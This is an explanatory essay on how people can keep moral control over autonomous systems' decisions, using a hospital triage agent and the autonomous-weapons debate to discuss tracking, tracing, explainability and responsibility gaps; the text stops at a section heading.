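# How a Machine Can Keep Its Decisions Under a Person's Moral Control

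## What is moral control over a machine's decisions?

Moral control is a person's capacity to make a machine's decisions respond to that person's moral reasons. The question of who has it arises whenever a machine makes decisions on someone's behalf that can harm or wrong other people, such as which patient gets treatment, what a car does just before a collision, or what a weapon fires at. Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but a hospital example is easier to start with.

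*Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated emergency unit in a hospital overwhelmed by a pandemic. The hospital has three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and everyone else goes home under a general physician's care. Sixteen patients arrive in quick succession, and more of them are severely ill than intensive care can hold. A card for each patient lists symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. In one version, the physician instructs a software agent beforehand, and the agent then assigns all sixteen patients by itself.

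Suppose the physician also has a stop button. Two severely ill men need the last intensive-care bed. One is seventy-four and fit, and the other is forty-five and in poor condition. The guidelines favour younger patients over older ones and fit patients over unfit ones, so they do not settle who should get it. The agent gives the bed to the younger man. The physician saw only a bed filling up, as two had before it, and nothing on the screen marked this assignment as a choice between youth and fitness. Pressing the button would have halted triage for everyone in the queue and left the bed empty, but it would not have made fitness count for more than age. She could stop the decision but had no say in the reasons for it. If the older man's family asks her why he did not get the bed, she has no reason of her own to give them.

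### Operational control and moral control

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system as capable of unsupervised operation and decision-making "to a certain extent", which is right because autonomy comes in degrees. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor whose definition appears in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguishes autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a robot arm that paints cars, runs through a fixed sequence in a place arranged for it, while an autonomous robot works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors register. The triage agent has no body, but it is closer to Sharkey's autonomous robot than to the paint arm, because the physician who instructs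 it does not know which patients it will meet.

Operational control means directly steering, approving or stopping the machine's actions. The physician with the button has a little of it. Van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO treat moral control as a person's capacity to make the system respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They start from the work of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who call this responsiveness tracking. The TNO group distinguishes moral control from subjective control, the person's experience of being in charge, and from normative control, the power to keep the machine within the rules of an outside authority such as a medical federation. A physician can feel in charge when she isn't. She can also keep the agent within the guidelines and still face the case of the two men and the one bed, which the guidelines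 don't settle, so the decision needs some other basis.

In the TNO researchers' experiment, volunteers played the physician, and the researchers scored moral control by checking whether each assignment matched values the volunteer had stated beforehand. A match is evidence of moral control, but not very strong evidence. An agent might favour married patients because of a quirk in its scoring rule and agree with its user by luck. The researchers make the same point about matching the guidelines. Because moral control is a capacity, we would also like to know whether the assignment would have been different if the physician's reasons had been different.

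Moral control does not guarantee good decisions either. A physician with bad priorities could have a great deal of moral control, and an agent could in principle allocate beds well with nobody in control. Someone who cares only about how many patients survive may wonder why the physician's reasons should matter. The usual reply is that she will be held responsible for the decision, so it should be one she can justify.

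A person can also have moral control without operational control. If the physician sets her priorities in the evening and the agent works through the night with no connection to her, she has no operational control. But if the agent applies her priorities correctly, her reasons still determine who gets the bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a person can exercise control in advance by specifying when and how the machine may act. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), a philosophical paper mainly about weapons, goes further. It distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it, and argues that the first kind is by nature under meaningful human control, even when nobody supervises it.

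That seems right in the ideal case, but not always in a hospital. The TNO group warns that an agent will meet patients for whom its instructions give no clear answer, and it will then have to improvise. When it improvises, it is no longer carrying out the physician's will. She sees another bed fill either way, so her moral control depends on a difference she cannot see, which is whether the agent is following her instructions or improvising.

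### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about human control usually classify machines by "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch, with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, set out the version that most of the weapons debate uses:

- With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
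- With a human on the loop, the robot selects targets and delivers force by itself, under an operator who can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, the robot does both without any human input or interaction.

The physician is in the loop when an agent recommends a bed and waits for her approval. She is on the loop when the agent assigns beds itself while she watches and can stop it. With the overnight agent, she is out of the loop, at least once she has finished giving it instructions. Here, "autonomous system" covers machines with a person on the loop or out of it. Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons makes the same distinction.

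The classification is based on who has to act before the machine does, or who may act to stop it. It therefore describes operational control and is a poor guide to moral control. For example, two weapons in the 2012 report were both designed with a human in the loop. Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket and sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide at once whether to fire. The South Korean SGR-1, a sentry robot on the border with the North, detects a person and alerts a command centre, where soldiers can speak to whoever is there before deciding whether to shoot. Only the soldiers have a chance to learn something that helps them judge whether shooting would be right.

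A person on the loop may have even less control. The American C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotics writer Peter Singer, who says the operator has half a second to veto the system's decision and that few operators are willing to challenge its judgement anyway. Going along with a machine when it is wrong is called overreliance. Human Rights Watch therefore also classes weapons as "fully autonomous" when they have a human on the loop in name but the supervision is too limited to count.

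### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. His ministry's doctrine, published two years earlier, described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone as a small technical step, and as entirely legal if the system could assess the requirements of the law of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, examines the tension between these statements. The paper points out that nobody envisages an autonomous weapon for which no human sets any parameters of the mission. If setting parameters is enough to count as human control, a promise of such control rules out no weapon that anyone envisages. The organisation therefore asked for "meaningful human control over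 individual attacks", and Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) credits it with the first use of the phrase.

Article 36 set three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information, including the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The third requirement responds to a fear behind the whole debate, that there will be a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

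The phrase came into wide use before its meaning was settled. It was a major theme at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and in the same year UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from it. That left unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The same ambiguity arises in the hospital, where a physician might control whether the agent runs at all, how it ranks patients, or who gets this bed, and she could have any one of these kinds of control without the others.

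Two years later Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to the talks, reduced the idea to two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A human who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

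The first premise reports an opinion, and one could dispute how widely people hold it. The second is a claim about what control is, and it applies well beyond weapons. Article 36 (2015) had already presented a version of it to British members of parliament. Horowitz and Scharre give the clearest illustration, taken from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Whenever a light bulb goes on, a person sitting in a room presses a button that fires a weapon. Although a human fires the weapon every time, human control over it is "far from meaningful".

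The person pressing the button in that room lacks control because they make no judgement. A person can have control without seeing the target directly. Horowitz and Scharre count a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range as being in control, even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. The pilot forms a judgement by combining the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the wider situation.

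How much a person has to know is harder to say. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without this since at least the catapult, so that most weapons in history would fail the standard, and that it doesn't identify what is new about autonomy. They propose instead that a person have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. This is a sensible minimum for soldiers, but it is too low for moral control. Giving the last bed to either of the two men may be lawful, but the physician still needs to know what decided the choice.

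A person can also have meaningful control over a weapon without firing each shot. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern, never about direct physical control, and it calls "the loop" an unhelpful construct. Article 36 demands a positive action by an operator, but its 2013 paper lets a single attack include several target objects. The operator must therefore take one deliberate, informed action per attack rather than one per target.

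### Machine ethics and explainable AI

Two research fields try to build what participants in the weapons debate asked for. Machine ethics, which Mitchell Waldrop named in *AI Magazine* in 1987, tries to get machines to behave in morally acceptable ways. Charisi and colleagues frame the engineering problem as how to make sure a machine does the right thing once a society has worked out what that is. One approach is to write the ethics down. In a system they describe, the agent holds a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", something outside the agent flags which principles each available action would breach, and the agent takes the least unethical action by that ranking. Another approach is to give a program pairs of actions, with a verdict on which is more ethical, and have it extract a general rule. The most ambitious aim is an artificial moral agent,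 which *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) characterises as a system that includes moral reasoning in its deliberation and can explain its behaviour in moral terms. This work offers a way to put the physician's reasons into the machine, but does not let her check that they are there.

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make a machine's decisions understandable to people. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that machine ethics needs explainability, because building ethics into a machine cannot justify trust in it when people have imperfect information about how it works, as they nearly always do. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) also treats an understandable explanation as something that an ethical machine should provide. But a complex system may not be able to provide one that is accurate. Charisi and colleagues note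 that such a system may weigh a million features, while an explanation that a person can read names only a handful. They conclude that any human-friendly account of the system is either a partly inaccurate simplification or "a complete lie". This conclusion is too harsh, because an explanation can leave things out without being a lie. A physician who hears that age outweighed fitness in a system's decision has learned something useful, provided that age really did outweigh fitness.

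### Three demands on the machine

Together, these literatures set three requirements for a machine: it should keep its user aware of the situation as it unfolds, show her the internal states behind its decisions, and explain those decisions in terms she understands. Roff and Moyes include all three in their discussion of transparency. They say operators should be able to question a system about its decisions, goals and reasoning, and should get enough feedback to know how it is performing in its surroundings. The requirements overlap, since showing a physician an agent's representation of the ward reveals an internal state and also informs her about the ward. They are still worth distinguishing, because a physician who lacks one cannot make up for it with the other two.

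Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening in the world, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The physician needs to know that one bed remains, that two men need it and that worse cases are probably on their way. With that knowledge she might send a severely ill but fit patient to the ward and hold the bed back, as some of the TNO volunteers did. *Responsible Autonomy* calls for shared awareness so that the person has enough information when she must intervene. Neither a display of the agent's workings nor an account of its last decision would show her an ambulance that the agent has not registered. But even if she knows everything about the ward, she may not know what the agent is about to do there.

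Transparency about internal states fills that gap. An internal state is whatever inside the machine determines its next action, including its goals, its picture of the surroundings, its plan, and its confidence. If the physician can inspect these states, she can notice before the bed is gone that the agent has recorded the older man as unfit, or that it plans to give the last bed to the next severe case, whoever that is. She can notice this even if she would not have thought to ask about it. But she still has to interpret what she sees. She can see priority scores of 0.71 and 0.68, but not whether the difference rests on something she would accept as a reason.

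An explanation gives the physician the agent's reason for a decision. If the reason is "He is younger, and age counted for more than fitness," she can compare it with her own view and reject it. She can then tell the agent to rank fitness first, or she can repeat the reason to the older man's family and defend it. Awareness of the ward and a screen full of scores do not give her a reason to judge. But an explanation covers one decision at a time and often comes after it, so a physician who relied on explanations alone would learn about the agent's mistakes only after they had affected a patient.

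Meeting all three demands does not by itself change who gets a bed. Roff and Moyes list timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention, as a separate element of control. In the hospital, a physician who finds out at midnight that the agent puts age before fitness needs a way to change the ranking and enough time to use it before the next patient arrives.

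## Why should responsibility depend on understanding the machine?

Giving the physician a way to inspect and question the agent costs time and money, and it may rule out the most accurate agents. The main argument for paying that price is about fairness. People will hold her responsible for who got the bed, and it seems wrong to do so if she could neither influence the decision nor understand it. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

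1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was bringing about.
2. A machine that learns can leave everyone who designed, sold or used it without enough control or knowledge.
3. So such a machine can cause a harm for which nobody is responsible.
4. We should prevent harms of that kind if we can.
5. So at least one person must get back enough control and knowledge to be responsible.

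The conclusion requires only that someone have this control and knowledge. It would take further argument to show either that this person must be the physician or that explanations are necessary.

### How a learning machine removes control and knowledge

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, supplied the first three steps and gave the problem its usual name. He starts with how we ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer states what a device will do in normal use, and a buyer who operates it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody's understanding of how to use a candle covers explosions. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through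 a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole.

Matthias then imagines that the vehicle can learn. It films the terrain it crosses, stores the images with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and steers by those estimates when it meets similar ground. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower raise the same difficulty. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work, not defects someone should have removed. If a lift strands an executive on the thirty-fourth floor and he misses a meeting, the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented it.

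People lose knowledge of the machine in a similar way. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to infer this by testing it. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine is too fast or has information that its supervisor lacks. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose.

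These cases do not all support Matthias equally well. He concedes in a note that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The designers of the cancer system accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, so they foresaw that some healthy people would get a frightening diagnosis, though not which people. Matthias must therefore hold that responsibility requires foreseeing the particular error, not only the kind of error. The loss of control is also greatest in machines that keep learning while in use. A hospital could stop the triage agent from learning before switching it on, and its behaviour would then no longer drift, though the physician might understand it no better.

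Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that moral practice and law must find some way to address the responsibility gap. He did not say how. It is also not obvious that every such gap needs closing, since people accept that no one is responsible for the sandstorm.

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons to mind if nobody is responsible for a machine's decision. They use the example of April, a Black woman whose job application a hiring system rejects because of her race and gender. First, a manager who can expect blame for such a rejection has a reason to take care over it. The second reason is justice. If nobody is responsible, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, who was also harmed and has nobody to blame. But people built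 the hiring system and other people chose to use it, so she seems entitled to more than a disaster victim is. This is an appeal to intuition, though a fairly strong one. It also explains why the sandstorm seems different, since nobody there wronged anyone.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) borrows its account of control from the debate on free will. This account does not require a person to steer every movement. If control did require that, nobody could control an autonomous system, and the argument would end in a ban. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which has two parts.

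The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person acting from that process would recognise a strong reason to act or not to act, and would then act on it. The person need not be able to bring about those circumstances himself. They only show what the process is like, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may fully accept that he ought to go out and help, but his phobia keeps him indoors, so the process that governs his behaviour does not respond to the reason.

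The process must also be the person's own. She must see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. A brainwashed person doesn't meet this condition, even if she responds to reasons very well, because the reasons are someone else's. Someone who tosses a coin over an important matter does meet it, because she knows she is leaving the matter to chance and is still responsible for the result.

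Fischer and Ravizza's account was about the workings of a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They appeal to the view that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. Many philosophers reject this view, but the extended account may not need it. Handing a decision to a machine is something a person does, like tossing a coin, and we can ask how well the arrangement she set up responds to reasons.

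The tracking condition is derived from the first part of guidance control, and the TNO group adopted it as its idea of moral control. It requires the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to people's moral reasons, however many layers of software separate the person from the effects. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if your belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose you are watching Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. You leave the room to make coffee and return to see Federer win. But rain stopped play while you were out, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later the match resumes and he wins again. Your belief that he won this year was true and based on good evidence, but you did not know it, because you would have believed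 the same thing if he had lost.

An autonomous system has to pass two tests of this kind. Its picture of the world must change when the morally relevant facts change, and its behaviour must change when the relevant people's moral reasons change. Success alone is not enough. A well-known image classifier could tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

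The tracing condition comes from the requirement that the process be the person's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. Tracing allows responsibility to begin before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

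### The last bed

Suppose the physician has told the agent to put younger patients first, and it gives the last intensive-care bed to the 45-year-old man, as she instructed. Suppose also that the agent learned its ranking from old admission records and picked up a preference for married patients. The younger man is married, and the older man is a widower. To test for tracking, someone could swap only the marital status on the two cards. If the bed now goes to the older man, the agent was responding to marriage. Someone could also change the instruction to "fittest first" and keep the original cards. If the younger man still gets the bed, the physician's reasons make no difference to the decision. The agent is then like the wolf classifier, and its choice matched her instruction only by luck.

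Tracing requires us to know who understood what. The engineers at the company that sold the agent have noticed its preference for married patients, but they think little of it because they assume that a physician reviews every assignment and is responsible for it. The physician knows that families will come to her for an answer, but she believes the agent simply applies her priorities. Each party has only half of the required understanding, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

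A single conversation could close this gap, and on this account users have a duty to start it by checking beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the collision-avoidance system can lock him into a manoeuvre he has reason to refuse. He can't inspect everything himself, so he depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, who may bear the responsibility if they fail him. Designers have a matching duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

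Transparency first enters the argument here, as a means of checking whether the agent tracks the physician's reasons. Swapping details on the cards would also show this, without anyone looking inside the agent or asking it to explain itself. Enough of these tests might satisfy the words "demonstrably and verifiably". But testers can only swap details they think of, and they might not have thought of marital status.

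### Reasons that move people and reasons that are good

A weakness of the tracking condition is that it is unclear which kind of reasons the machine should track. Philosophers distinguish "motivating" reasons, the considerations a person acts on, from "normative" reasons, the facts that count for or against an action. The two can differ because a person may act on bad reasons or never think of good ones.

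Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, since it does what she wants for the reasons she has. They say that such control is compatible with wicked aims. But they also say that the tracking condition is not morally neutral, because deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow. It is hard to see how the wish to gain an advantage through an unlawful attack could be relevant in that sense.

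Both readings have problems. If tracking concerns the reasons that move people, it is easy to achieve, and a bigoted physician whose agent refuses beds to foreigners has full control. If it concerns good reasons, the commander's weapon is out of human control in the very case where she is most obviously to blame, so a person can be responsible without having control.

Wood (2026), who distinguished extending a user's will from offloading it, argues against the condition with an everyday example. His office has a thermostat that senses how warm he feels and learns to keep him comfortable. A colleague visits who will fall ill if the room is cold. Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, failing to respond to a moral reason that applied to him. Wood argues that he still controlled the thermostat throughout, and that the failure was his own because he forgot to think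 of his colleague.

That seems right, and it counts against the demand that a system respond to every good reason its user has. It counts less against the demand that a system respond only to reasons the user has settled on, because Wood never gave the thermostat a reason involving his colleague. The example is also unusually simple, since a thermostat regulates one quantity and its user can feel the result. The physician has no such direct way to tell whether the agent followed her ranking or made something up.

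The reasons that move people are the right ones for deciding who is responsible, and it was a mistake to expect the tracking condition to guarantee good conduct as well. But moral control takes a little more than having one's motives carried out. A physician may type "youngest first" and then be appalled when the agent applies this to two patients born a month apart. The agent responded to her stated reason, but not to what she would have said on seeing the case. If moral control requires reasons she would stand by after seeing their consequences, she has to be able to see those consequences, which gives her a reason to want to understand the machine that is unrelated to closing a responsibility gap.

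### From knowledge to explanation

The responsible person must know enough, but it doesn't follow that a machine must supply the knowledge by explaining itself. Baum and his co-authors try to supply the missing argument. To be directly responsible for an action, they argue, you must be in a position to know it under the description that matters morally. Someone who flips a switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on a light but not for the death. Now suppose that Herbert, the manager who makes the final hiring decision, rejects April because an accredited system recommended it. He knows he is rejecting an applicant but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could help him find out. Even if the system relied on her college, hobbies and postcode instead of her race, seeing that list might make him suspicious.

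They add a second argument, from disagreement. Herbert has read the applications himself and puts April in the top three, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased. Or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert had not considered. He cannot tell which, so whatever he does will be arbitrary. If the company tells him to follow the system only when he agrees with it, there was no point in buying it. What Herbert needs is the system's reasons, meaning the considerations it relied on, whether or not they were good ones. He can then weigh them against his own, as he would with a colleague. (What such an explanation should look like is a separate question, which comes up later.)

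The second argument is too strong. Suppose the company had a record of a hundred earlier disagreements, and the system had turned out to be right in eighty. Herbert would then have good reason to defer to the system without hearing its reasons. But he could not learn from the record whether he was discriminating against April, so the first argument still holds.

Both arguments also concern systems that make recommendations while a person decides. Baum and his co-authors defend that arrangement because tracing responsibility to developers or buyers often fails when many people contributed and perhaps none could have foreseen the harm. But they accept that fully automatic systems may be better when there is no time for a handover, as in some driving emergencies, even if they leave a responsibility gap. An explanation from the overnight triage agent would reach the physician after the bed had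 been assigned. It could make her knowingly responsible for letting the agent continue the next night, but not for that decision.

Knowledge is also only part of what she needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. They arrive at four conditions:

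- Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot, but a broken button, or an objection that nobody reads, gives a person no power at all.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, and what each possible intervention would achieve.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. A job so dull that any normal person's attention would wander takes this away.
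- Fitting intentions are, roughly, wanting to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A physician who sees the agent failing and could stop it, but lets it run because she hopes the hospital will scrap it, is fully responsible but is not an effective overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to job design. It links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy at work, and suggests that satisfying work may make fitting intentions more likely, though it cannot guarantee them.

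On this account, an explanation is only one measure that could improve one of the four conditions, and the overseer does not need perfect knowledge. An explanation doesn't help someone who can't act on it or has stopped paying attention. But the account is about averting risks, and in the choice between two sick men, even a better overseer could not prevent one of them from going without the bed.

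### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) notes that they prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London argues that where causal knowledge is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and verify it by careful testing. Plausible explanations have misled doctors before. If a hospital may give a patient lithium on the strength of trials, it is unclear why it should be barred from using a well-tested but opaque machine.

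One answer to London is that a test can miss what the machine is responding to, as with the wolves and the snow. He can accept this and ask for better tests, including some with huskies in the snow. His argument is weaker when there is no agreed result to test against. A trial can show whether an agent predicts survival accurately, but not whether a younger man should get a bed before a fitter one, because no later event will prove either answer right. So the physician may need only good evidence of reliability for the agent's predictions, but she still needs to know how it ranks the patients.

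Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the demand that AI be explainable. He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on its context and the harm it could do, not on what makes it. Many uses of AI are harmless, and requiring all AI to be explainable would deprive us of their benefits for no gain. The catch, he says, is that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and if we know that, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need a machine that learns.

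The first half of this is correct, and it helps the physician. The choice between the two men would need reasons if she made it herself, so it still needs them when the agent makes it. The dilemma is less convincing. People can often recognise an unacceptable reason without being able to list the acceptable ones in advance. The physician would reject marital status as a reason as soon as she saw it, but she might never have thought to forbid it. A hospital could also let a machine learn how to estimate survival, which is hard to write down, and keep the rule for using the estimates visible.

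Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. We accept a judge's or an official's reasons without asking what went on in their brains, even though their decisions are subject to biases they do not notice. A machine should not have to reveal its inner workings in more detail than we ask of a person.

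This is an argument against demanding every weight in a network, but not against asking for reasons, which we also expect from judges. Zerilli and his co-authors are close to Baum and his co-authors on this point. We may have grounds to be stricter with machines in one way. When a physician says that she chose the younger man because of his age, we have a lifetime's experience of how such statements relate to what people do. A machine can produce the same sentence by a process that had nothing to do with its decision, and we have much less experience of how its statements relate to what it does.

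Wood takes this argument furthest, applying it to weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He thinks a commander can keep control of such a weapon, even if its workings are opaque, by limiting its targets and use beforehand and by tying each deployment to a definite human decision. Suppose a weapon may attack only ships, and only within a fixed area of open sea with no civilian vessels. The commander needs to know that it will keep to those limits, but how it tells one warship from another matters much less. Wood assumes that the people involved are trying in good faith to obey the law.

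Limits work well here because they remove the moral choices before the machine starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly propose separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, likewise ask designers to define the morally loaded situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those it can technically handle. But some choices are hard to remove this way. A hospital can forbid the agent to leave a bed empty or to send a severely ill patient home, but the agent could still give the last bed to either of the two men who need it. Wood's commander can do without an explanation to the extent that the limits leave nothing morally important to decide, but triage always involves morally important decisions that limits don't settle.

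### Responsibility without understanding

The replies so far are based on the assumption that someone must understand a machine to be responsible for what it does. Several philosophers deny this, or deny that this person has to be near the machine. Miller (2025) argues that unpredictable weapons may create no moral gap. If politicians and commanders know, or should know, that a weapon may behave unpredictably and kill innocent people, and they deploy it anyway, they are responsible when it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information are jointly responsible with them. On this view, knowing that you do not understand a machine can be enough to make you responsible for what it does.

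In the hospital case, this shifts attention from the physician to the board that bought the agent, which seems a clear improvement. Matthias's programmer and manufacturer would also have less of an excuse, since both knew that their machines would make errors of some kind. But Miller still thinks that understanding matters. He thinks that controllers must be competent and know how the technology is being used, and that institutions should design controllers' roles and equipment to let them exercise moral judgement. He would prohibit weapons with no human on the loop.

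His argument works best when deploying the machine was reckless. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, considers the harder case, where nobody was careless. A well-run care home uses a lifting robot that its makers developed with gerontologists and physical therapists. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists. Porter grants that the people involved lacked control and knowledge at that moment, but denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility. She argues that those who delegated the task, including the staff who used the robot and the people who designed and approved it, remain responsible for what their delegate does.

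She separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "responsible". The first is whether the harm is attributable to these people, so that it makes sense to assess them morally for it. It is, because they delegated to the robot. The second is whether they deserve blame. They do if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk it imposed. A care home that uses a robot to spare its staff heavy lifting and help its residents stand may well justify a small risk. If it does, and no one was negligent, the injury is attributable to people who are not to blame for it.

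If Porter is right, the first step of the original argument is false as stated, because a person can be responsible for an outcome she neither controlled nor understood at the time. Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility takes several forms, including having an action attributed to you, having to answer for it, and being liable to blame or sanction, and that our practices are flexible enough to find a suitable form when machines are involved. Baum and his co-authors disagree about cases like April's. They say it gives her something to have a person who can explain and regret her rejection, but she may reasonably want to be angry with a person who wronged her.

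These views weaken the argument from the gap more than they weaken the case for understanding. Suppose the hospital board accepts full responsibility for the agent. The older man's family can now blame someone, sue someone, and get an apology. But neither they nor the board can learn why he did not get the bed, so the board can't say whether the same thing should happen tomorrow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is meant to ensure there are always people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame after an accident. A person who knows what the machine is doing serves that purpose much better than an institution that is willing to pay.

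### The person who takes the blame

Answering the argument too literally is also dangerous. If the problem is that nobody is responsible, an organisation can solve it on paper by appointing somebody. That person may end up in the position Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Two of her cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, attention settled more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were trying to manage.

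The physician with a stop button fits this description. She was on duty and could have pressed it. But under the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, blaming her would be unfair, because she had no power to change the ranking and did not know that the agent was choosing between youth and fitness. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the same idea to design, requiring that the responsibility a system assigns to people be in proportion to their ability and authority to control it. An organisation that wants to hold the physician responsible for the ranking must therefore let her change it. Otherwise, it must look for the responsible person elsewhere.

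Explanations can make her position worse if she doesn't also have that authority. Before the hospital added them, she could truthfully say that she did not know why the agent chose the younger man. Once the reason has appeared on her screen, among dozens of others on a busy night, she can no longer say that, even if she had no time to read it and no way to act on it.

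## What must a person know while the machine is acting?

The machine's explanation is of little use to a physician who has lost track of the ward. If she doesn't know that only one intensive-care bed remains, she will read "age counted for more than fitness" as a note about one patient and won't realize that she has only a few minutes to object. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem for decades in pilots and plant operators. One of their main findings is that people who supervise a machine tend to lose the knowledge they need to supervise it.

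### Perceiving, understanding, foreseeing

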